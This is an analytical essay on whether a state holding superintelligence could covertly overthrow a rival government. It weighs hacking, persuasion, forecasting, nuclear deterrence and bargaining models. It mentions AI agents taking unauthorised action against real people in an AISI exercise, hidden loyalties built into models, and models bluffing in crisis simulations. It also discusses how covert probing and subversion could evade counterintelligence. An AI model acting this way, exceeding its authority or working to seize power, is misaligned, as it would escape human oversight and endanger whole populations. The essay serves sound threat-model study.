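Most of the protections are familiar. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organisations to take services off the internet that don't need to be online, fix flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect old systems that nobody can maintain, and practise isolating damaged systems while keeping critical services running. He acknowledged that this advice wasn't new, but said it had become more urgent.

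AI can help with the repairs. In July 2026, AISI's engineers used advanced models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. Defenders can have AI inspect everything they own before an attacker reaches it, and Forethought recommends that governments do this before they deploy powerful systems widely. Mistakes still get through, even at AISI, which presumably thinks about these dangers as hard as anyone. It later built Zero Energy with the routing error that helped the models. In another AISI exercise, which compared seven models over 122 runs on two simulated networks, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

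How well AI-assisted repair works for the trailing state depends on how far behind it is. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap for such models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that this finding doesn't predict whether they will match the closed models' more recent jumps. One generation of models can matter a lot, as when GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed them all. Still, a system's owner can find flaws more easily than an attacker can, so an older model may be able to defend a network that it couldn't break into.

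Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that defence can hold for a while. In December 2027 of their scenario, the American and Chinese companies have AI systems of similar ability and extreme security, and the Chinese one works entirely inside a single guarded zone. The result is a "cyberwarfare deadlock", which lasts only while the two sides are about equal. By February the American AI speeds up research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold, and the balance is shifting. Even then the American agents only slow the Chinese programme, so something other than breaking in from outside brings the government down.

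Each defence also has gaps. Isolating a network keeps intruders out and makes it harder for an AI to negotiate with a foreign one, but it doesn't protect against a hidden loyalty built into the software before it is installed. Buying from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends for military AI, limits the damage from any one tampered model. But some units will then have worse systems than the best supplier could offer, and generals preparing for war may not accept that. The most reliable protection is to keep enough armed people who can act without the machines.

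### Automating for fear of a coup

A ruler who worries about coups may want to replace those people with machines that never refuse an order, even one to shoot at neighbours. This can look better than dividing the army into rival forces, which risks civil war. A rival using the methods in the last two sections would also have far fewer officers to persuade or reassure.

A ruler who automates his army gives up the protection of numbers. A plotter has to win over many officers to turn a human army, and any of them might report the approach, whereas a single flaw or disloyal model could be enough to turn a whole automated force at once. Keeping soldiers who could take over if the machines failed is also risky, because they could overthrow the ruler, and the more he fears them, the fewer he will want to keep. He could divide his machines as earlier rulers divided their armies, with models from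 different developers watching each other, but a country with one leading AI company may have only one system good enough for the job.

Forethought expects that militaries facing a serious threat would deploy AI systems before checking them properly. A leading state that frightened its rival into automating quickly would therefore make the rival easier to disarm, intentionally or not.

All of this takes time, which is a problem for Alexander's version of the argument, in which the leading state has reason to act at once. Unless China had already handed much of its army and police over to AI, the Party would still rely mostly on humans to keep it in power, and they could fire their weapons even if every computer in the country stopped working. The leading state could wait for its rival to automate, as it does in *AI 2027*, but by then the rival would probably have its own superintelligence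 guarding its systems. Waiting would help only if that superintelligence turned out to be disloyal or much weaker than the leading state's.

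## Whether superior planning is enough

A defender of Alexander's argument could object to judging persuasion, bribery and hacking one at a time, because a good strategist would combine them. A superintelligence might leak a recording that sets two generals against each other, pay a railway union to strike, and cut off the interior ministry's telephones during the hour it most needs them. Intelligence services can already attempt each of these, but on this view a much better planner could coordinate them well enough to topple a government able to withstand any one of them.

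### Three conquests

The usual precedent is the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers who seized large territories overseas in the early 1500s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described it in a 2020 blog post for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and two years later he ruled the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and captured its emperor in an ambush at their first meeting. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

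Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the conquistadors were also more cunning. They knew whom to recruit, which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate. They had learned this from experience, since the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century and Pizarro could copy Cortés. On this view, a superintelligence would need only about as large an edge over its opponents as Cortés had over his, and could succeed without miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything.

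In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a "diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. This fits well with the coordination models, in which people also join the side they expect to win.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the same precedent, suggesting that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower its rivals as completely as the Spaniards overpowered the Aztecs. But their reason, given in a passage about superweapons, is that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so only Kokotajlo's version of the comparison is evidence about planning.

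### What the conquerors had besides cunning

By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so about 99 percent of his army was local. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and points out that the region's peoples were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest of them. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main partners, had their own city, army and reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. Kokotajlo fairly counts winning such allies as part of the conquistadors' skill, but skill can recruit only people who are willing, and no Chinese province has its own army, as the Tlaxcalans did.

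Disease also helped the Spanish. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo thinks such accounts exaggerate, because smallpox killed Cortés's allies too and he still had to fight his way in against a huge army. He adds that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque took ports and did not topple the great empires around them. The Aztec and Inca empires, which did fall, both suffered epidemics, and the Incas were also fighting a civil war.

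It is harder to judge how much luck mattered. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors were nearly wiped out several times, and that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved. The conquistadors may have been good at recovering from near-defeat, but that doesn't show that their plans reliably worked.

The conquests were also extremely bloody, though Cortés first tried something closer to a bloodless takeover. In November 1519 he seized the emperor Moctezuma in his own capital, Tenochtitlán, and ruled through him for about half a year. While Cortés was away fighting a Spanish force sent to arrest him, the men he had left behind massacred people at a religious festival, and the city revolted. The Spaniards fled with heavy losses and retook the city only after a siege of about three months that left it in ruins.

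The Battle of Plassey in 1757 is a closer match for Alexander's purposes. Robert Clive of the British East India Company, with about 3,000 men, defeated the nawab of Bengal's much larger army. He won because he had secretly promised the throne to one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside. Hundreds died, far fewer than in Mexico. But Bengali bankers and courtiers already wanted the nawab gone, so Clive was joining a conspiracy that had local roots. Mir Jafar then took over the existing throne, and the Company didn't govern Bengal itself until some years later.

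Kokotajlo believes the conquistadors' cunning came from experience. If he is right, the analogy is weaker still, because nobody has experience of overthrowing a nuclear-armed great power. Greater intelligence might make up for this, as he suggests. But the Inca emperor seems not to have known what had happened to Moctezuma, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has spent three decades studying the collapse of the Soviet Union.

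### Why 1989 surprised everyone

Unexpected events can also defeat a plan, and political upheavals may be hard for any mind to foresee. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran reports a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened. Only 5 percent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informers, and they knew a great deal about what people said in private, but they still couldn't save the state.

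Because people had hidden their real preferences, nobody could see how close the country was to a cascade. A superintelligence that could read millions of private messages might estimate people's thresholds much better than the secret police did. But some of the information doesn't exist until the last moment. Helmut Hackenberg, the party official in Leipzig, may not have known on the morning of 9 October what he would do that evening. Small errors also matter, since in Kuran's group of ten, a planner whose estimates were off by ten points couldn't have known whether to expect one protester or nine.

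It is also hard to pick out the rare moment when a government is ready to fall. Coup attempts occur in about 4 percent of country-years. Imagine a system that raises the alarm in 90 percent of the years with an attempt and in only 10 percent of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.04}{0.9\times0.04+0.1\times0.96}\approx 0.27$$

so nearly three alarms in four would be false, even though the system is right 90 percent of the time.

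Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that we have thought of every method, but it doesn't show that intelligence can overcome every obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Political forecasts may have a similar limit, but nobody knows where it lies. Among humans, at least, skilled forecasters can predict events much further ahead. The article cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found in 2015 that the best forecasters were as reliable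 about events 300 days away as ordinary ones were about events 60 days away.

### Steering without a forecast

A planner may not need to predict an upheaval if it can try something small, watch what happens and adjust. The conquistadors worked this way. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he invaded and learned about its politics as he went.

Suppose a plot has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working. If a single failure ruins it, the plot succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. Now let the plotter try each failed step once more, unless the failure exposes the plot, which happens with probability $d$. The chance of success becomes

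$$\left(0.9+0.1\,(1-d)\times0.9\right)^{10}$$

The plot's chance of success is about 90 percent if failures never expose it, 69 percent if they do so three times in ten, and 35 percent if they always do, which is the same as if the plotter couldn't adjust at all. The numbers are invented, but they show why a defender of the argument should care so much about secrecy, since being able to adjust helps a plotter only when mistakes stay hidden.

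Some probing would be almost impossible to detect. Chinese police deal with many local protests over wages, land and housing, and an outsider could study how they respond without having caused any of them. But police who tolerate a crowd of unpaid builders may behave differently when the regime is in danger. To learn whether a particular colonel would disobey an order to fire, someone has to present him with a similar choice, and he then knows he is being tested. A superintelligence could instead disguise its tests as ordinary events, such as a rumour about unpaid pensions in his regiment. But the more a test reveals about his loyalty, the more it resembles what counterintelligence officers look for, and their own AI might notice a string of odd events around the same few units.

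Faster thinking also can't shorten the time that probing takes. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a human still has to wait for the generals to hold their next meeting. With the three-month lead in Alexander's example, it might complete only a few rounds of probing.

### How well AI forecasts

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting world events, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, and what Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, so a holder of superintelligence wouldn't be the only one with a good forecaster. Forecasts in the cup reach about four months ahead, close to the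 lead Alexander imagines.

The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum analyst, found that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices it was shown.

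*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. AI has very quickly more or less caught up with the best human forecasters, but it hasn't yet become the vastly better strategist that the argument depends on.

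A plotter also has to predict what a particular action would cause, such as whether a general would resign because someone released a recording. That is harder than forecasting whether he will resign this year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions (what will happen if something else does) about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Answers to causal questions are even harder to check. The institute is studying them with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real coup.

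AI forecasters may also be weakest on events without precedent. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of their advantage to speed, which lets them base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed research, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. No superintelligence has overthrown a great power, so there are no historical frequencies for forecasting one doing so.

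### Simulated crises

Unlike a forecaster, a plotter has to act against an opponent who is also acting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this by having three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is among the strongest now. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

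The models bluffed without being told to and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Their results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. A strategist whose skill varies this much with deadlines would be a poor choice for Alexander's situation, where a rival is three months behind.

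No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, which is the more discouraging result for a bloodless plan. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. A government that took advice from such models might be very hard to frighten out of office. Human leaders might give in sooner. Payne cites earlier research by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

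Payne was previously sceptical about AI in this role. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that AI is ill-suited to tasks that need empathy and an understanding of context, and that a system that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. His new results weaken this doubt, but the models he tested were reasoning about other language models rather than people.

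| | Metaculus Cup | Payne's simulation | Toppling a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on events | None | Direct | Direct |
| Opponent | None | One AI model | A government, its officials and probably its AI |
| Options | Give a probability | Choose from about 30 moves | Anything people or machines can be made to do |
| Attempts | Many questions | 21 games | Perhaps one |

The simulation also treats each state as a single leader, whose orders take effect unless a random accident makes them more aggressive. In Leipzig, Lisbon and Moscow, governments and plotters lost because their own people refused orders or stalled, which nobody in Payne's game can do.

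## Whether nuclear weapons protect a government from being overthrown

Moctezuma could not harm Spain, and the nawab of Bengal could not harm Britain, but China's missiles could reach American cities in about half an hour. Anyone planning to overthrow the Communist Party has to consider what its leaders might do with those missiles if they were losing power. Nuclear strategists have mostly asked whether nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion, and they have good reasons to think so. It is much less clear whether the weapons also protect it from subversion.

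### Why nobody invades North Korea

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating nuclear force after a nuclear first strike. Enough of its weapons must survive the attack, so nuclear states hide them in submarines, move them around on trucks and keep them in hardened silos. An enemy, however strong, can't safely attack unless it can destroy nearly all of them at once.

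James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that superintelligence is unlikely to change the security that nuclear weapons give a state. His essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he thinks nuclear weapons are revolutionary because a state can use them on enemy cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but now it is quite secure against invasion.

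Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, and Fearon suggests he might be willing to launch if he thought he was losing power.

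Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which followed their Foreign Affairs article on the subject. Winter-Levy says that a stronger state can put a lot of pressure on a nuclear-armed one, but risks escalation if it threatens something like the regime's survival. Regime change is therefore among the riskiest things to demand of a nuclear-armed ruler.

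### Could a superintelligence disarm the other side?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Lalwani lists three ways to do this: destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks its leaders use to command them, or build missile defences that can stop whatever it launches.

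A splendid first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 200 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

and on average two survive. The numbers are invented, but one missed submarine can be worse than two missed trucks, since it may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also make the search harder without advanced technology, for example by putting netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. Missile defence has similar problems. Even if it were perfect, Fearon points out, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or send them into its ports underwater.

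Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues the opposite, that a large lead in AI could threaten a state's ability to launch a second strike. Another of his posts, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggests that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. His case is strongest if AI improves very quickly. Winter-Levy argues that the crucial question is whether a lead in AI turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If America suddenly got much better at analysing data it already had, a rival might not notice, and so might not know that it needed to respond, whereas it would notice if America filled the oceans with sensors.

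Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, and that this doesn't make it improbable. The objection is fair, but much of Fearon's argument concerns testing, and nobody can rehearse a strike on every Chinese launcher and submarine. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's claim to know where they all were without question, let alone risk American cities on it.

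A disarming strike would not be bloodless. Winter-Levy describes it as firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons at another country. Missile defences kill nobody, but they take years to build, and the rival can see them being built. That leaves the command networks, which a cyberattack might disable quickly and without killing anyone. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government.

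This suggests that the holder of a superintelligence could, in principle, overthrow a nuclear-armed government without bloodshed by cutting its leaders off from their missiles for a few days and removing them from power in that time. But some nuclear states have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leadership was wiped out. Leaders who suddenly lost contact with their missiles might also mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

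### Staying below the nuclear threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could upend the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. As examples of weapons that could provide subnuclear dominance, they give a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones.

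These weapons might win a dispute over an island. They seem less likely to force out a government, because the target would still have its nuclear missiles and would be most willing to use them when its own survival was at stake. A weapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure would also kill many people. Subversion is more promising for an attacker who wants to avoid both nuclear retaliation and mass deaths. At least against one country, it might achieve what would otherwise take a strategic monopoly, while leaving the missiles intact.

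A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, describes how America might undermine China in small steps, none of which would be worth a nuclear war. America would build overwhelming conventional forces, use propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over Taiwan was unwinnable, and hold back Chinese industry with attacks it could deny. It is hard to predict which demand would provoke a nuclear response, since that may depend on a leader's pride or his troubles at home. The attacker's AI would therefore have to simulate or manipulate the leader's decisions very accurately.

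The post takes these methods seriously but concludes that they would probably fail against China, which is Alexander's example. China has its own AI industry and could use AI advisers to check what its leaders are told. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the post considers it more vulnerable in the long run, and smaller nuclear powers more vulnerable still.

### What the Soviet arsenal couldn't do

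The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1991. Within months of the failed August coup, the republics were leaving one after another. On 25 December Gorbachev resigned and passed control of the weapons to Yeltsin, who had done more than almost anyone to end the Soviet state. Using the weapons to keep power would have been pointless, because the people taking over lived in Moscow, Kyiv and Minsk, and the officers in charge of the missiles would soon be working for the new governments.

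Pakistan had a much smaller upheaval in October 1999, a year after its first declared nuclear tests, when the army removed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, without bloodshed. Nuclear weapons did not protect him because the army that overthrew him also controlled them.

Nuclear deterrence works best when a ruler can tell that an attack has begun, knows who is responsible, has an enemy target to hit, and can count on his own forces to obey. An invasion usually meets these conditions, but a foreign plot that works through labor strikes, leaked recordings and disaffected generals may meet none of them. The ruler may see no clear moment to launch, and if he waits until the generals have changed sides, he may no longer be able to.

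But neither the Soviet nor the Pakistani case involved a foreign power carrying out a plan to overthrow the government. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against reckless nationalism. The post credits American economic pressure with contributing to the Soviet collapse, but this pressure was mostly open and lasted for decades. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if they had caught the Americans organising the republics' departure. Gorbachev was also unusually reluctant to use force, and another leader might have used it.

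Fearon says less about subversion than about invasion. He expects AI to make propaganda more effective, but thinks the likely result is more distrust and division. He finds it fanciful that anyone could quickly get a huge majority to believe whatever the propagandist wanted. He isn't sure what could be done if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in that case.

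That is reasonable for an essay about military power, but it leaves out a large part of the danger to a government worried about being overthrown. Extortion and bribery are ordinary intelligence work, and a superintelligence wouldn't need anything like mind control to do them better. Fearon gives strong reasons to think that China's missiles would keep American troops out of Beijing, but much weaker reasons to think that they would keep the Politburo in office.

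### Who is behind the crowd?

Suppose a nuclear-armed government faces a large and surprisingly well-organised uprising, and its leaders suspect a foreign superintelligence is behind it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses how states might deter attacks on their AI programmes. The editors note that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination, unlike a large missile strike, might stay covert, which undermines any threat to punish the attacker. Subversion is at least as hard to trace, because most of the people who carry it out may not know that a foreign power is involved.

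The same uncertainty can lead a government to blame a foreign power for an uprising that its own citizens started. Suppose that good organisation appears in 90 percent of foreign-run uprisings and 30 percent of genuine ones. If leaders initially think there is a 5 percent chance that a foreign power is behind any given uprising, then after seeing a well-organised one they should put the chance at

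$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.3\times0.95}\approx 0.14$$

Now suppose they know that a rival has superintelligence, and their initial estimate is 30 percent. Seeing the same crowd, organised in the same way, raises it to 56 percent. The figures are made up, but they show how a rival's superintelligence could make genuine protests look like an attack even if nobody had ever used it for subversion.

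Leaders of nuclear states already suspect foreign plots when they are in trouble. In June 1991 the head of the KGB told a closed session of the Soviet parliament that the CIA was cultivating agents of influence among Soviet citizens. In 2022 Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, blamed Washington for the parliamentary vote that removed him. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in June 2023, the American government told Russia that it wasn't involved. President Biden said afterwards that he had wanted to give Vladimir Putin no excuse to blame the West. None of these crises led to a nuclear threat against the supposed plotters, which is some reassurance. But a country known to have a superintelligence would find it much harder to convince others that it wasn't involved.

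AI advisers might make the mistake more likely. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. An adviser trained to look for foreign interference could mistake a genuine protest for it. A leader who overruled the adviser would also have to wonder whether the foreign power had tampered with it.

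The government may be equally unsure about its weapons. Fearon notes that if a missile system fails a routine check, its owner may not know whether an enemy caused the failure. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems. Leaders who think they are about to lose control of both public order and their missiles have a reason to act quickly.

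### Would anyone believe the threat?

A government that feared this could publicly threaten to answer foreign subversion with nuclear weapons. The threat seems hard to believe. A ruler who loses power may face prison or exile, but if he launches at America he will probably die, along with much of his country. Nuclear states have also tolerated serious provocations. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has hit targets related to Russia's nuclear capabilities and that Iran has aimed missiles at Israel's nuclear facilities. Neither Russia nor Israel replied with nuclear weapons.

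However, neither of those attacks was about to remove the government, and a ruler who expects a firing squad may think he has little to lose. He could also put his forces on alert, move his launchers out of their bases and let local commanders fire without further orders. Each step raises the risk of a war that nobody intends, so it is a bid in Fearon's auction. This kind of threat is easier to believe than a threat to launch deliberately, because the ruler doesn't have to choose suicide to carry it out.

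Letting local commanders fire on their own authority is also a risk for the ruler, because it gives officers more power just when he has most reason to doubt them. Still, he needs far fewer loyal officers to launch missiles than to clear protesters from the capital. A few loyal missile crews, perhaps far from the capital and hearing only what their commander tells them, could destroy several foreign cities. A superintelligence that had won over most of the army would therefore still have to worry about those crews.

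### When "bloodless" could be a promise

Anyone who promises a bloodless overthrow also has to account for the attempts that fail. If there is a 1 percent chance that a collapsing government launches its nuclear weapons, and a launch would kill ten million people, the expected number of deaths is 100,000. To bring that below 100, the chance of a launch would have to be less than one in 100,000. No government has ever fallen to a superintelligence, so it is hard to see how anyone could know the risk that precisely, or how a superintelligence could prove to the president ordering the overthrow that the risk was low enough.

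The promise of bloodless regime change would be most believable if the regime fell as the Soviet Union did, with missile crews still obeying their usual commanders, the commanders accepting the new government, and the old leaders expecting to live comfortably after losing power. Alternatively, the holder of the superintelligence could first make sure that the weapons didn't work, but it would have to be sure about every one of them without testing any.

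A foreign power would have particular trouble reassuring the old leaders. Gorbachev could negotiate his pension and country house with Yeltsin, who was going to run the country and so could keep his word. A foreign government that hides its part in the plot can't promise the ruler anything. If it reveals itself to offer him a safe exile, it also confirms who is attacking him while he may still be able to launch his nuclear weapons.

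## Whether the leading state would use it

Suppose a president believes that her country's superintelligence could bring down a rival government with hardly any deaths. She could order it to do so, or she could tell the rival what the superintelligence can do and demand whatever she wants, such as an end to the rival's AI programme. A threat that works takes less effort than an overthrow, so anyone who claims she would be tempted to overthrow the rival has to explain why she wouldn't stop at the threat. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle about war for decades.

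### How costs leave room for a deal

Thirty years before his essay on superintelligence, Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree on the result they expect and skip the fighting. In his example, two people are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth

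$$0.5\times 100-20=30$$

dollars to each of them, and both prefer any split between $30 and $70 to a fight.

More generally, if state A wins with probability $p$ and fighting costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

$$p-c_A \quad\text{and}\quad p+c_B$$

This bargaining range is $c_A+c_B$ wide, so it exists only because fighting is costly. If fighting costs each side $1 instead of $20, both sides prefer a split to fighting only if it falls between $49 and $51.

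A takeover with few losses would narrow the range of deals that two states both prefer to fighting in the same way, but it wouldn't close it. As Fearon points out, reducing the losses from an attack doesn't in itself give either side a reason to break a deal. But a narrow range leaves little room for mistakes. When a fight costs $20, the two people will fail to find a split only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent, for example if each is 75 percent sure of winning. When it costs $1, a total above 102 percent is enough. Two governments, each advised by its own AI, could easily disagree by that much about whether an overthrow would succeed.

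Fearon argues that states can usually bargain even over an issue that seems impossible to split, such as who governs a country, because they can add money or other issues to the deal. His example of such an issue is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. In a deal of this kind, the leading state might let the rival's rulers stay if they shut down their data centres. The political scientist Robert Powell (not the Powell who counted coups) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He shows that even when two sides can't divide the stake, there are agreements they both prefer to fighting. They fail to reach them because neither can rely on the other to keep its word.

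### When power is about to shift

Keeping a bargain is hardest when one side is about to become much stronger. That side can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will want to renegotiate. Fearon argues that this is the real cause of preventive war. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

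Suppose everything the two states are competing over is worth 1 in total, with 0.1 of it coming now and 0.9 after the leading state has its superintelligence. The states are evenly matched today, so war now would give the trailing state an even chance of winning everything. After subtracting its losses of 0.2 from fighting, war now is worth $0.5-0.2=0.30$ to it. Later, the leading state could take over with probability 0.95. Suppose also that the trailing state would then make the offers. This assumption is the most favorable to peace, because the trailing state can offer just enough to make a takeover not worthwhile and keep the rest.

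| | Takeover costs the leading state 0.20 | Takeover costs the leading state 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is worth, to the leading state | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 |
| Share the trailing state can keep later | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Peace is worth, to the trailing state, at most | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.163 |
| War now is worth, to the trailing state | 0.30 | 0.30 |
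| Result | Peace holds | War now pays |

The break-even point is a takeover cost of about 0.17. Below that, the trailing state does better by fighting immediately than by waiting.

Powell's general rule explains the result. War breaks out when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, avoiding war now saves each side 0.2, or 0.4 in total. The leading state could secure 0.30 by force today. If a takeover costs 0.20, the state could secure $0.9\times0.75=0.675$ later. That is a gain of 0.375, just under 0.4, so peace holds. If a takeover costs 0.02, the gain is 0.537, which exceeds 0.4, so war breaks out.

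The numbers are invented, and a 95 percent chance of success is far higher than the evidence on coups, persuasion or hacking supports. But leaders would act on their own estimates. Preventive war is more likely if a takeover requires few resources. But if the leading state made the later offers instead, it would leave the trailing state with almost nothing, and the trailing state would gain by going to war now even if a takeover required many resources.

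### Why the leading state might not wait

According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states won't start wars, because they gain by keeping the peace while they grow. The paper cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that went to war anyway. By the models' logic, the leading state should keep the peace until it has a superintelligence. Its position then reverses, because with a rival three months behind, as in Alexander's example, its advantage is at its peak and about to shrink.

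The same method gives a rough idea of what it would do. Let the 0.1 now stand for the months of monopoly and the 0.9 for everything after the rival catches up. A takeover attempt costs $k$, whoever makes it. If the leading state acts now, it wins with probability 0.95, so acting is worth $0.95-k$. If it waits, either side could later try to overthrow the other with an even chance of success. The leading state, making the offers this time, would have to leave its rival $0.5-k$, so waiting is worth

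$$0.1+0.9\,(0.5+k)$$

With $k$ at 0.30, acting is worth 0.65 and waiting is worth 0.82, so the leading state waits. With $k$ at 0.02, acting is worth 0.93 and waiting only 0.568, so it acts. The lower $k$ raises the value of acting. It also lowers the value of waiting, because a method that makes it easy for Washington to topple Beijing this spring would make it easy for Beijing to topple Washington in the summer.

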